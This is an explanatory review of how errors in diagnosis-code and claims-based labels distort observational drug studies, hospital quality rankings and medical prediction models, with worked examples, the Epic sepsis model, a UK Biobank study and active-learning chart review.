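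Even when label errors only make an effect look weaker, the estimate may not be a cautious one. *Biases in COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness studies using cohort design* describes studies that counted COVID-19 hospital admissions from billing data, which included people without symptoms who came to hospital for another reason and tested positive. Suppose that a vaccine cuts the risk of a true COVID-19 admission from 1% to 0.1%, and that these other cases add 0.2 percentage points to the risk in each group. The observed risks are then 1.2% and 0.3%, and the vaccine's apparent effectiveness falls from 90% to 75%. In a drug safety study, the same kind of error would make a harmful drug look safer.

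### How often does another definition change the result?

A 2023 survey by the group behind the DEVELOP-RCD guidance covered 222 observational studies of drug effects, all published in 2018 and based on routinely collected health data. Only 59 of them (26.6%) reported using a validated algorithm, and most of those relied on a test that someone else had published. *Importance of accurately identifying disease in studies using electronic health records* examined two studies that did the same. Both drew their patients from the Ontario Diabetes Database and cited a separate development study to show that the database identified diabetes well.

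Some of the 222 studies repeated their analysis with an alternative algorithm, and 24 reported both results. In their guidance, Wang and colleagues summarise what happened by writing that 18.2–45.5% of studies gave different effect estimates. The range is not a margin of error. Its two ends refer to different parts of a study:

| What the alternative algorithm defined | Studies with a different effect estimate |
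|---|---|
| The exposure | 18.2% |
| The study's patients | 20% |
| The outcome | 45.5% |

The outcome may matter most because even a small loss of specificity can distort a risk ratio. But these percentages come from very few studies. If 45.5% means 5 out of 11, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 77%. The 24 studies may also be unusual, because researchers who test a second definition may be more careful than others, or more worried about their first one. A different result shows only that the choice of algorithm mattered, not which result was closer to the truth.

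More recent evidence from Japan suggests that validation has not become more common. Ishiguro and Nonaka (2025), in *Trends in the use of validated claims-based algorithms*, reviewed drug companies' product-monitoring plans published by January 2023. The companies intended to use insurance claims to study 68 questions about safety or effectiveness, and planned to use a validated algorithm for 15 of them (22.1%). The share fell from 9 of 31 questions in 2017–18 to 2 of 19 in 2021–22. With so few questions, the fall could be due to chance, but Ishiguro and Nonaka suggest that guidance from the Japanese regulator contributed by clarifying that companies had to validate only in limited situations.

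All three effectiveness questions were to have a validated algorithm, compared with 12 of the 65 safety questions. If the concern is patients' health, safety questions need validated algorithms more, because false positives tend to hide a drug's harms.

### Three definitions of breast cancer

A larger test of alternative definitions appeared in October 2026. *Electronic health record phenotype choice and real-world outcome estimates* applied three definitions of newly diagnosed invasive breast cancer to TriNetX, a network that pools health records, not insurance claims, from many healthcare organisations. Starting from 82 million women, the definitions selected groups of very different sizes:

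| Definition | Women selected |
|---|---|
| One breast cancer code | 1,450,233 |
| Two codes within 90 days | 678,739 |
| One code plus cancer treatment | 578,576 |

More than half of the women with one code had no second code within 90 days. The researchers then compared the definitions in pairs. They matched each woman in one group to a similar woman in the other, using age, race, body mass index and other measures of general health, and compared death rates from day 180 onward. The hazard ratio is the death rate under the stricter definition divided by the rate under the looser one:

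| Comparison | Up to 1 year | Up to 3 years | Up to 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code plus treatment vs one code | 1.32 | 1.29 | 1.26 |
| Two codes vs one code | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| Code plus treatment vs two codes | 1.17 | 1.14 | 1.13 |

In every comparison, women who met a stricter definition were more likely to die than those who met a looser one. They also went to an emergency department sooner. Chance is very unlikely to explain these differences, since even the ratio of 1.32 has a confidence interval of 1.27 to 1.36. The true differences may be larger, because any woman who meets a stricter definition has at least one code and so also qualifies for the loosest group. If the matched groups shared many women, the overlap would pull the ratios towards 1.

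The ratio does not show that the strictest definition is the most accurate, because the definition could produce the same ratio by removing women who never had cancer or by removing women who did. Suppose 1,000 women have a breast cancer code, of whom 700 have a 5% risk of dying within a year and 300 have a 1% risk. The overall risk is 3.8%. A stricter definition that keeps only the 700 has a risk of 5%, which is 1.32 times as high.

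The stricter definition is more accurate if the 300 were healthy women whose scans came back clear. But if they had small tumours and were treated at a hospital outside the network, it has excluded real cases and now covers only the more serious ones. The death rates would be the same either way, so only the women's charts or a cancer registry could show which had happened, and the TriNetX study used neither.

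Matching doesn't solve the problem either, because the researchers had no information on tumour stage, grade or receptor status, which largely determine a patient's outlook. They also checked two outcomes that the choice of definition should barely affect, appendicitis and fracture of the upper thigh bone. Neither differed significantly between the groups after correction for the number of tests. This makes a general fault in the records less likely, but the check would not detect a difference in how advanced the cancers were.

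Label errors are most dangerous when a study selects its two groups in different ways. Everyone who takes a new cancer drug has received treatment. If a researcher compared these patients with women who had only a single claims code, the treated group could have a death rate about 30% higher before the drug had any effect.

### Errors in what a study adjusts for

Studies also use labels to adjust for patients' other illnesses, or comorbidities. When codes miss some of these illnesses, some of the confounding remains, as with the Danish obesity codes. This can make a study show an effect where none exists, even when the errors are random.

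Suppose a drug has no effect, but doctors prescribe it mainly to healthier people. A serious illness that raises the risk of death from 2% to 10% affects 20% of people on the drug and 50% of the others. Without adjustment, people on the drug have 0.60 times the others' risk of death. Adjusting perfectly for the illness would bring the ratio to 1.0. If the codes identify only 40% of people with the illness, the adjusted ratio is 0.70, and the drug still appears to prevent about 30% of deaths.

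Ogburn and VanderWeele, in *On the Nondifferential Misclassification*, proved that adjusting for a yes/no factor recorded with non-differential errors usually only partly corrects the result, leaving it between the unadjusted figure and the true one. The exception is a factor that reverses the treatment's effect, so that the treatment helps people with the factor and harms those without it.

A sensitivity of 40% is not unusually low. Daskivich and colleagues (2018), in *Electronic Health Record Problem Lists*, studied 1,596 men with prostate cancer at two hospitals for US veterans. They calculated each man's Charlson score, which adds up points for serious illnesses, once from the doctors' notes and once from the coded "problem list" in his health record. The list is not a claim, though Daskivich and colleagues argue that outpatient claims often draw on it. Compared with the notes, it captured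 46% of diabetes, 23% of heart failure and 8% of heart attacks, and its errors ruined the score as a guide to survival:

| Charlson score | Died of other causes within 10 years, score from notes | Died of other causes within 10 years, score from problem list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 55% |
| 1 | 57% | 64% |
| 2 | 64% | 62% |
| 3 or more | 83% | 58% |

Men rated sickest from the notes were twice as likely to die as those rated healthiest, but when the ratings came from the problem list, the two groups had almost the same risk. The records are from around 2000. Modern problem lists may be better, but Daskivich and colleagues doubt it because clinicians still have little reason to keep them up to date.

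Using diagnosis codes as labels can even reverse the apparent association between a condition and death. In *Identifying health conditions in older adults in textual health records*, Lin, Kuukka and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search the notes of 102,525 Finnish patients for incontinence, and compared the results with diagnosis codes from the same records. Patients with incontinence in their notes died at 1.99 times the rate of others of the same age and sex, while patients with an incontinence code died at 0.65 times the rate. The two methods mostly found different people, since searching the notes identified only 31% of the patients with a code. This may be because doctors code incontinence when a fairly healthy patient asks for treatment, but only mention it in the notes when a patient is frail. A model trained on the codes would then associate incontinence with good health.

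### Which hospital looks worse?

The same scores affect how regulators and insurers judge hospitals. To avoid penalising hospitals that treat sicker patients, they use risk adjustment, which compares a hospital's actual deaths with the number expected from its patients' ages and illnesses. If a hospital records fewer illnesses, its expected number of deaths falls, so its results look worse.

Suppose that two hospitals each treat 1,000 patients, that 400 of them have an illness that raises the risk of death from 2% to 10%, and that both provide equally good care. Hospital A codes the illness in 90% of the patients who have it and Hospital B in 50%:

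| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the illness coded | 360 | 200 |
| Expected deaths | 48.8 | 36 |
| Actual deaths | 52 | 52 |
| Actual ÷ expected | 1.07 | 1.44 |

Hospital B appears to have 44% more deaths than expected only because its paperwork is worse. Real hospitals also differ in this way. *Lower comorbidity scores and severity levels in Veterans Health Administration hospitals* (2024) reports that US veterans' hospitals record fewer and milder illnesses, while admissions covered by Medicare have the highest comorbidity and severity scores. It recommends that comparisons between hospitals account for differences in coding.

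For sepsis, label errors affect which patients are counted as well as the adjustment. If one hospital codes sepsis only in its 100 sickest patients and 30 of them die, its death rate is 30%. If another hospital has the same patients but also codes 200 milder cases, 10 of them fatal, its death rate is 13% (40 of 300). Differences in diagnosis and coding can distort such comparisons between hospitals, according to *Variation in identifying sepsis and organ dysfunction*, which compared claims with clinical data from 193 US hospitals.

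Better data can change hospital rankings considerably. In one group of US hospitals, adding clinical information to the risk adjustment for sepsis deaths moved 21 of the 50 hospitals in the worst quarter to a better one, and 14 of the 50 in the best quarter to a worse one. But in another US comparison, adding laboratory results to a claims-based model moved only 2.6% of hospitals by more than one fifth of the ranking. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a hospital near the edge of a quarter can cross it after a tiny change, while the second comparison's figure counts only large moves.

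German researchers disagree about whether such rankings are fair. *Development and validation of risk-adjusted quality indicators for the long-term outcome* argues for a set of sepsis measures based on insurance claims because they predict patients' outcomes about as well as models that use clinical data. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* concludes that administrative data can't be used to compare hospitals because the accuracy of sepsis coding varies too much between them.

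Rhee and colleagues (2019) found that a model with laboratory results and life-support data was better calibrated than one with administrative data alone, meaning that its predicted death rates were closer to the actual ones. But even a well-calibrated model can be unfair to a particular hospital. In the example above, Hospital B's codes could separate its sicker patients from its healthier ones, so the model would predict fairly well which of them would die. It would still predict too few deaths there overall, and the hospital would rank badly. A fair test would have to check whether the codes are equally complete at each hospital, which requires reading charts at all of them.

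## What do medical AI models learn when diagnosis codes are their labels?

Hospitals and insurers use AI models to predict who has a disease or will soon develop it. To train these models, developers need data from many patients with known outcomes. Reading so many charts is impractical, so they usually take the outcome from a diagnosis code. The code is then a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the condition they want to predict. Wrong labels distort the comparison between two groups in a drug study, but in a predictive model they can change every patient's score, and the usual tests may not reveal the problem.

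### The model learns who gets diagnosed

A patient gets a code only if she sees a doctor, the doctor recognises the disease and somebody records it. A model trained on codes predicts whether all three happen. This matters most in case finding, when choosing which people without a diagnosis to test.

Suppose that 1,000 people see their doctor often and 1,000 rarely do, and that 100 people in each group have diabetes. Doctors have coded 75 of the cases among the frequent visitors but only 25 among the others:

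| | Frequent visitors | Rare visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Have diabetes | 100 | 100 |
| Have a diabetes code | 75 | 25 |
| Risk that a model learns from the codes | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Have no code | 925 | 975 |
| Have diabetes but no code | 25 (2.7%) | 75 (7.7%) |

The model would send the frequent visitors for testing first, although undiagnosed diabetes is almost three times as common among the rare visitors.

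In the best-known example of a harmful proxy, the label was cost rather than a diagnosis code. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. It predicted each patient's future costs from insurance claims, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

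A test of how well the algorithm predicted costs would not have revealed this, because patients in the two groups with the same score had about the same costs. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a new version. The main change was to the label, which became a mixture of health and cost. The new version reduced the gap in illness between Black and White patients with the same score by 84%.

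### The inputs contain the doctor's suspicion

Label leakage occurs when a model's inputs include information that exists only because someone already suspected or treated the disease. For example, a model trained to predict metastasis codes from claims would soon learn that bone scans often come before them. It would raise Doreen Pike's risk score after her scan on 10 March, and a test would count this as a correct prediction four weeks ahead of the code on 7 April. But her oncologist ordered the scan because they already suspected metastasis on 3 March, so the warning would be useless.

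Researchers have studied leakage most closely in sepsis. Epic, which makes health record software used by many US hospitals, built a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who helped test the first version, objected that Epic had defined sepsis by "billing codes alone", according to Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021). Hospitals bill for sepsis when a clinician has recognised it, so a model trained on those bills learns partly to predict whether clinicians already think a patient has sepsis.

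Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether the model gave useful warnings before clinicians acted. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. A perfect model scores 1, and a coin toss 0.5. The study covered about 77,000 adults in hospital at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of whom had sepsis:

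| Predictions that count | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Those before a clinician ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |
| Those before any sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis | 0.47 |

Epic's sepsis model did no better than chance at the point when a warning would have helped most. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspected that some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) adds that such data can make a model look very accurate but may reach the record too late to help. Epic replied that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and found that it helped patients. Leakage of clinicians' suspicion into the inputs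 may not explain the whole fall in accuracy, since sepsis is also harder to predict earlier on, when patients are less visibly ill.

The first version also performed poorly at other hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with more than 900,000 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that alerts in two county emergency departments came a median of 0 minutes before the onset of sepsis.

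Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, each hospital system trains it on its own patients, and its label no longer comes from billing but from Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition that software can apply to health records. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran this version silently during 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts and found an AUROC of 0.89. The AUROC did not fall when they counted only predictions made before the first order for a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. The second version therefore seems to depend much less on clinicians' suspicion than the first. Because Epic changed several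 things at once, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the new label.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found similar AUROCs, between 0.82 and 0.92, in four US health systems, but also many false alarms. In Massachusetts, only 11.4% of the patients whom the model flagged at one typical cut-off had sepsis.

The clinical label still depends on when a clinician acted, because the Massachusetts study used Sepsis-3 to date the onset of sepsis from a culture or antibiotics. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. They would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time, while the median warning in Massachusetts came 3.4 hours before onset. If the survey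 reflects what doctors would do at the bedside, many of these "early" warnings would come after a good clinician had already treated the patient. But doctors may be quicker to suspect sepsis in a survey about it, so the real gap is probably smaller.

### The test data contain the same mistakes

Developers normally test a model on patients it has not seen. If those patients' outcomes also come from codes, the test measures how well the model predicts codes. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 people have a disease and that only 400 of them have a code for it. Nobody without the disease has the code. The table compares a model that identifies everyone with the disease and a model that identifies everyone with the code:

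| | Perfect at finding the disease | Perfect at finding the code |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 1,000 | 400 |
| Flagged people with a code | 400 | 400 |
| PPV according to the codes | **40%** | **100%** |
| Sensitivity according to the codes | 100% | 100% |
| True PPV | 100% | 100% |
| True sensitivity | 100% | 40% |

The test counts 600 correct predictions as false alarms. A developer who trusted it would choose the model that misses 60% of cases over the perfect one.

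As with any faulty reference standard, neither a held-out split nor external validation reveals gaps in the training patients' codes if the test patients' codes have the same gaps.

The damage depends on whether anything predicts which cases get a code. If doctors coded a random 40% of cases, no model could find all the coded cases and have an apparent PPV above 40%. The model that was best at finding the disease would still score highest, and only its published accuracy would be wrong. If coding follows a pattern, such as how often people see a doctor, a model can improve its score by learning that pattern, so a model that is worse at finding the disease can score higher.

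### Blood tests for everyone: the UK Biobank study

Researchers usually can't tell which pattern applies, because doctors order blood tests only for patients they have a reason to test. But UK Biobank, the British research cohort, took blood from every participant who joined between 2006 and 2010. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared the results for 186,449 of these participants with their medical records, which came from general practices, hospitals, prescriptions and the participants themselves, not from insurance claims.

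Jeong and colleagues looked for blood values in the range for diabetes, chronic kidney disease and anaemia, and checked whether each person already had a diagnosis or treatment on record:

| | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with values in the disease range | 6,663 | 1,967 | 7,600 |
| No record of the condition | 1,245 (19%) | 628 (32%) | 4,694 (62%) |
| Of those without a record, share who got one within five years | 81% | 55% | 31% |

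A lack of later testing does not explain the slow recording, because general practices retested between 85% and 97% of the people without a record, depending on the condition. Even after a practice found an abnormal value, only 37% of people with kidney-disease-range values and 38% of those with anaemia-range values had a record within a year, compared with 81% of those with diabetes-range values.

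Among people whose haemoglobin was less than 0.5 g/dL below the anaemia threshold, only 23% had a record of anaemia within five years. Some doctors may have reasonably decided that such a borderline result didn't need a diagnosis. But even among people at least 2 g/dL below the threshold, only 54% had a record.

The missing records also followed a pattern. Among people with diabetes-range values, 99% of those who had taken the relevant blood test in the previous year already had a record of diabetes, compared with 39% of the others. Jeong and colleagues could predict who had a record from facts such as age and recent doctor visits. In the tenth of people with the lowest predicted chance, 20% had a record, compared with 98% in the highest tenth. This contradicts the assumption in standard positive-unlabelled learning that coding is random. Part of the pattern may be leakage, because people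 see their doctor more often after a diagnosis.

#### How many cases does the wrong label miss?

Jeong and colleagues then trained models by gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. Every model used the same information from before enrolment and none of the blood results. One version learned from existing records, and another from the blood tests of people without a record. The researchers used each version to pick the 10% of unrecorded people with the highest scores, then counted how many had values in the disease range:

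| Cases found per 1,000 people tested | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 7.5 | 3.7 | 30 |
| Model trained on records | 15.2 | 13.2 | 64.7 |
| Model trained on blood tests | 20.5 | 17.1 | 91.6 |
| Shortfall from using records | 26% | 23% | 29% |

The models trained on records still found at least twice as many cases as random testing, so a flawed label can produce a useful model. But the shortfall was larger for more serious disease. The model trained on records found 48% fewer cases of haemoglobin below 11 g/dL.

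Wrong labels may not account for the whole shortfall. The model trained on blood tests learned only from people without a recorded diagnosis, the same group it was later used to rank, while the model trained on records learned from everyone. In a closer comparison, Jeong and colleagues trained both models on everyone and changed only the label. One model's label counted only recorded cases, and the other's also counted people with blood values in the disease range. The model trained on records alone found 8% to 20% fewer cases. This probably understates the effect of the label, because most cases in the improved label still came from records.

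The type of model mattered too. With logistic regression, the records and the blood tests gave almost the same result for kidney disease until the researchers removed the detailed code history from the inputs.

#### Which groups gain from a better label?

Jeong and colleagues found that anaemia was more likely to be recorded in poorer and non-white patients, although people often assume that these groups' diseases go unrecorded. Among participants with anaemia but no record of it at enrolment, 36% of the most deprived fifth got a record within five years, compared with 25% of the least deprived fifth, and 44% of non-white participants got one, compared with 30% of white participants. Differences in severity did not explain these gaps, and removing codes for inherited blood disorders only reduced the ethnic gap from 14 to 11 percentage points. Correcting the anaemia labels on the assumption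 that disadvantaged groups are under-diagnosed would therefore have made them worse.

Among non-white participants, the model trained on records found 32% of unrecorded diabetes cases, while the model trained on blood tests found 89%. Among white participants, both found 18%. But the model trained on blood tests also selected 74% of non-white participants without a recorded diagnosis for testing, up from 26%. About 3% of those it selected had diabetes-range values, roughly the same share as with the other model.

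Some of that gain may also be false. The study used HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, which can be higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar. So a blood test can also be a biased label, even though it does not depend on who visits a doctor.

#### Why later diagnoses favour a different model

A common way to test a predictive model is to see who receives a diagnosis in the following years. Jeong and colleagues scored four anaemia models in this way and also against the blood tests from enrolment:

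| What the anaemia model learned from | AUROC for a diagnosis within five years | AUROC for low haemoglobin at enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses in the next five years | **0.696** | 0.628 |
| Existing records or blood tests | 0.648 | 0.678 |
| Existing records | 0.642 | 0.655 |
| Blood tests | 0.634 | **0.710** |

The best model in each test was the worst in the other, while the two in between kept the same order. One reason is that most people with unrecorded anaemia still had no diagnosis five years later, so identifying them did not improve a model's score. Another is that 90% of the people whose anaemia was first recorded two to five years after enrolment had normal haemoglobin when they enrolled, and many of them had probably developed anaemia since. Later diagnoses are therefore a reasonable target for predicting who will be diagnosed, but a poor one for finding people who are already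 anaemic.

For diabetes, which doctors recorded much faster, a model trained on later diagnoses found as many current cases as one trained on blood tests. But of the people whose diabetes first appeared in the records within a year of enrolment, 48% already had diabetes-range values when they enrolled, so a model that appears to predict their diabetes may only be detecting disease they already had.

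The blood tests are an imperfect reference standard because a single abnormal value is not enough for a diagnosis. Kidney disease, for example, has to persist before a doctor can diagnose it. When UK Biobank retested some participants a few years later, only 26% of those who had anaemia-range values but no recorded diagnosis still had such values. The figure was 70% for kidney disease and 43% for diabetes, though the diabetes result came from only 23 people. These percentages exclude people diagnosed between the tests, whose disease was more likely to have lasted.

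UK Biobank's volunteers are also healthier and less deprived than the British population. The gaps could be larger or smaller in insurance claims, because payment rules affect which diseases doctors code.

### What do current models use as labels?

Developers now train large models on entire histories of codes, often by having the model predict missing or future entries. They need disease labels only later, when they adapt the model to predict a particular disease and when they test it.

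In *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model*, Aratake, Tosaki and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on insurance claims from a sample of 2.3 million patients at 32 hospitals. They then adapted the models to predict who would get a first code for high blood pressure or chronic kidney disease within a year, or a first prescription for one of two drugs. They don't report comparing the disease codes with patients' charts, which would have been impossible because Japanese law prohibits re-identifying the anonymised patients.

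The prescription labels are more trustworthy than the disease labels. A prescription record is close to what the model predicts, which is whether a doctor prescribed the drug. A first code for kidney disease may mean that the disease is new, that a doctor has just noticed it, or that the patient has just changed hospitals, because the data do not reliably link a patient's records across hospitals. The models generally predicted prescriptions better than diseases. Aratake and colleagues suggest this is because guidelines make prescribing more regular, but cleaner labels and longer patient histories could also have helped.

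Larger models predicted the disease codes better, but this does not show that they recognised disease better. Aratake and colleagues adapted each model with only 100 to 1,000 labelled patients, so a team with access to charts could address this problem by checking every label.

*Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) used Taiwanese national insurance records on more than 3 million patients and data on 2 million Americans to predict cancers and heart disease a year ahead. To find more cases, the researchers accepted any code in a disease's broad category, and they chose comparison patients who had no code related to the disease. Broad codes also include more false cases, and anyone with an undiagnosed disease counts as healthy. The researchers did not link the data to any outside source, so they could not check the cancer labels against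 a registry.

Predicting a year ahead protects against some leakage because it keeps the final scans and biopsies out of the inputs. *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025) tested two large models, one of them the generative model CEHR-GPT, on hospital records. Their predictions three years before a cancer diagnosis were better than a simpler model's predictions one year before. Doctors are unlikely to have suspected most of these cancers three years early, so it is harder to explain this result by their suspicions.

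A long interval does not remove the influence of who gets diagnosed. A generative model published in 2025 was trained on long sequences of diagnosis codes. Jeong and colleagues note that its developers acknowledge that it also learns patterns that only reflect how researchers collected the data.

#### A dementia system that predicts a diagnosis

Even models with much richer inputs may take their labels from codes. *A Multidisciplinary AI Board for Multimodal Dementia Characterization and Risk Assessment* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Cerebra, a system of AI agents that analyse health records, clinical notes and scans. A patient counts as having dementia once the record contains a dementia diagnosis or a dementia drug, and as cognitively normal if there is no code for dementia or mild cognitive impairment. Onset therefore means the date of the first such diagnosis or drug in the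 record, which may be years after the first symptoms. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such labels "may be noisy, incomplete, and temporally imprecise".

One of their results suggests leakage. In the year before the recorded diagnosis, the evidence Cerebra cited included confusion, memory loss and "established dementia", so some patients' notes may have mentioned dementia before the label's onset date. But leakage does not seem to dominate the results. It should improve predictions most just before a diagnosis, yet the AUROC was lower for predictions one year ahead (0.75) than for three years ahead (0.80).

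Cerebra also helped six clinicians predict which patients would get a dementia diagnosis within three years, raising their accuracy from 65.8% to 83.3%. The outcome was again a diagnosis, so a clinician who correctly recognised dementia in a patient whose doctors never recorded it would have been marked wrong. Testing whether Cerebra also helps clinicians recognise undiagnosed dementia would require specialists to examine every patient.

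#### Fractures: a better case for codes

Codes should work better as labels for a sudden event that nearly always brings the patient to hospital, such as a hip fracture. *Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Osteoporotic Fracture Risk Prediction Using Administrative Health Data* (Hansen, Leth and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven sets of models that predict fractures from coded data, including German insurance claims. The best AUROCs ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 for hip fractures and from 0.58 to 0.82 for broader groups of fractures. Better labels may partly explain the higher range for hip fractures, but hip fractures may also be easier to predict.

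Hansen and colleagues rated the risk of bias as low in five of the seven studies, but only two had tested their models on outside data. They warn that any accuracy figure must be weighed against possible discrepancies between administrative data and "clinical reality". Testing a model on outside data cannot measure those discrepancies if the fractures in that data are also identified from diagnosis codes.

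The models would not be ready for use even with accurate labels. One of the German models had an estimated PPV of only 2–3%, because few people break a bone in any given period.

### Which harms have researchers demonstrated?

The 2019 cost study provides the clearest evidence of harm from a proxy label. Health systems were using the algorithm on real patients, and it directed extra help away from Black patients who were as ill as the white patients it selected. The study did not measure how much the Black patients' health suffered as a result.

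The evidence on sepsis is less direct. Hospitals used Epic's first model, and in the two county emergency departments it raised no alert for 3,180 of the 5,433 patients who had sepsis. But doctors may have recognised many of those cases themselves, and the study did not show that anyone received worse care because of the model. The evidence also does not separate the effect of the billing labels from that of the model's other weaknesses.

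Jeong and colleagues showed that labels from records make a model miss cases, but only in an experiment. Nobody used the models to decide whom to test, and the researchers could not estimate how much the patients who were missed would have benefited from earlier treatment.

Other harms are plausible but so far mostly theoretical. If doctors test mainly the people a model selects, those people will receive most of the new codes, and a later model trained on these codes will appear to confirm the earlier one. In the diabetes example, people who rarely see a doctor would look healthier each time the developer retrained the model.

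Errors that no one can trace could also harm individual patients. In *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that a method can correct for wrong labels on average without showing whose predictions are wrong. They give the example of a disease that affects 10% of patients and a test that misses a tenth of the cases. Only 1% of all the results are wrong, but any patient who tests negative could have the disease.

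A predicted label can do further damage if the next person or computer treats it as a fact. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) describes a hypothetical patient with chest pain. An AI model gives the patient a 52% chance of acid reflux and a 30% chance of a dangerous heart, lung or artery problem. If the hospital's software passes on only "reflux", the patient's risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days appears to be 0.1%, but it is about 5.6% when all the possible diagnoses are included. An insurer that uses diagnosis codes to decide whether to pay for a scan could then refuse to pay for a patient who urgently needs one.

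## Can cheaper chart review, including by language models, supply better labels?

Researchers and developers rely on codes mainly because reading charts is expensive. Schuemie, Ostropolets and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized patient profile review using large language models for case adjudication*, put the typical cost of manual review at $100 per patient, or $100 million for a million patients. Researchers can reduce this cost by reading fewer charts, choosing them better or having software read them. The resulting labels can be better than codes alone, but errors remain in the labels for charts that no person reads.

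### Reading charts only where two algorithms disagree

In *Development and validation of case-finding algorithms for recurrence of breast cancer*, the Alberta team combined its high-sensitivity and high-PPV trees. The two disagreed on 45 of the 598 women (7.5%), and only those women needed a chart review. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Women | True recurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Both trees: recurrence | 99 | 91 |
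| The trees disagree | 45 | 23 |
| Both trees: no recurrence | 454 | 7 |

Reading the 45 charts confirms 23 recurrences that the stricter tree missed and removes 22 false labels that the more sensitive tree added. Combining the trees with this review gives a sensitivity of 94.2% and a PPV of 93.4%. Nobody reads the charts on which the trees agree, so 7 missed recurrences and 8 false labels remain. The figures cover the whole cohort, including the patients used for tuning. They also depend on the reader of the 45 charts making no mistakes, because the answers come from the review that served as the reference standard.

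If only 5% of women had a recurrence, the same error rates would produce about 53 disagreements per 1,000 women. PPV would be about 75%, compared with 44% for the high-sensitivity tree alone. For a million women, reviewers would need to read 53,000 charts. At half an hour each, that would take about 13 years of full-time work, compared with 250 years to review every chart.

An earlier American study, *Enhancing Breast Cancer Recurrence Algorithms Through Selective Use of Medical Record Data* (2015), used the same approach with previously published algorithms, mainly in a cohort of 1,535 women. Most of the algorithms designed specifically for recurrence did worse in these women than their developers had reported. Two algorithms used alone had sensitivities of 57.1% and 74.6%. Pairing algorithms and reading 10.6% of the records gave a sensitivity of 81.3% and a PPV of 98.1%. A pair can find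 more recurrences than either algorithm alone because a recurrence flagged by only one of them still counts if the chart confirms it.

Aiello Bowles, Kroenke and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of algorithms using automated health plan data*, tested what happens if nobody reads the disputed charts. They paired algorithms for 600 Americans with early breast cancer and settled every disagreement the same way, then compared the results with chart review:

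| Disagreements count as | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recurrence | 64% (44–80%) | 98% | 72% |
| Recurrence | 80% (49–94%) | 83% | 29% |

The second version labelled 505 of the 600 people, which is consistent with a specificity of 83% only if the sample contained a far higher proportion of labelled people than the population did and the researchers reweighted the results. Just 95 of the charts belonged to people whom neither algorithm had labelled, which helps explain why the intervals for sensitivity are so wide.

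Aiello Bowles and colleagues also estimated the associations between various risk factors and recurrence, and most were of similar size whichever definition they used. This would be surprising for a strong risk factor. If a factor doubled the risk from 5% to 10% and errors were equally common with and without it, the first version would give a ratio of about 1.6 and the second about 1.2. The agreement may mean that most of the factors had small effects, in which case it is weak evidence of how the labels would perform in a study of a large effect.

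### Choosing the most useful charts

Active learning picks the charts that should improve a model most. Suppose a model gives three women a 2%, 50% and 98% chance of recurrence. A rule called uncertainty sampling picks the second woman's chart, because the other two would probably confirm what the model already predicts. Other rules pick patients who differ most from those already reviewed, or patients for whom several versions of the model give different predictions. After each batch of charts, the researchers retrain the model and choose again.

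In *RELEAP*, Yang, Pollak and colleagues (2025) let a program learn how to mix these three rules. They used health records, not claims, from 238,119 patients at Duke University's hospitals, and corrected labels for smoking, not for a disease. Only 9% of the patients had a smoking code, although about 30% had reported that they smoked or used to.

RELEAP starts with smoking labels predicted from codes. In each round, it picks 3,000 patients, replaces their labels with better ones and retrains a model that predicts lung cancer. If the lung cancer predictions improve, RELEAP gives more weight to the mix of rules that chose those patients. It optimises the accuracy of the lung cancer model rather than the accuracy of the smoking labels.

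| Smoking labels given to the lung cancer model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Predicted from codes | 0.774 |
| 63,000 corrected, chosen by RELEAP | 0.805 |
| 63,000 corrected, chosen by uncertainty sampling alone | 0.807 |
| All corrected | 0.807 |

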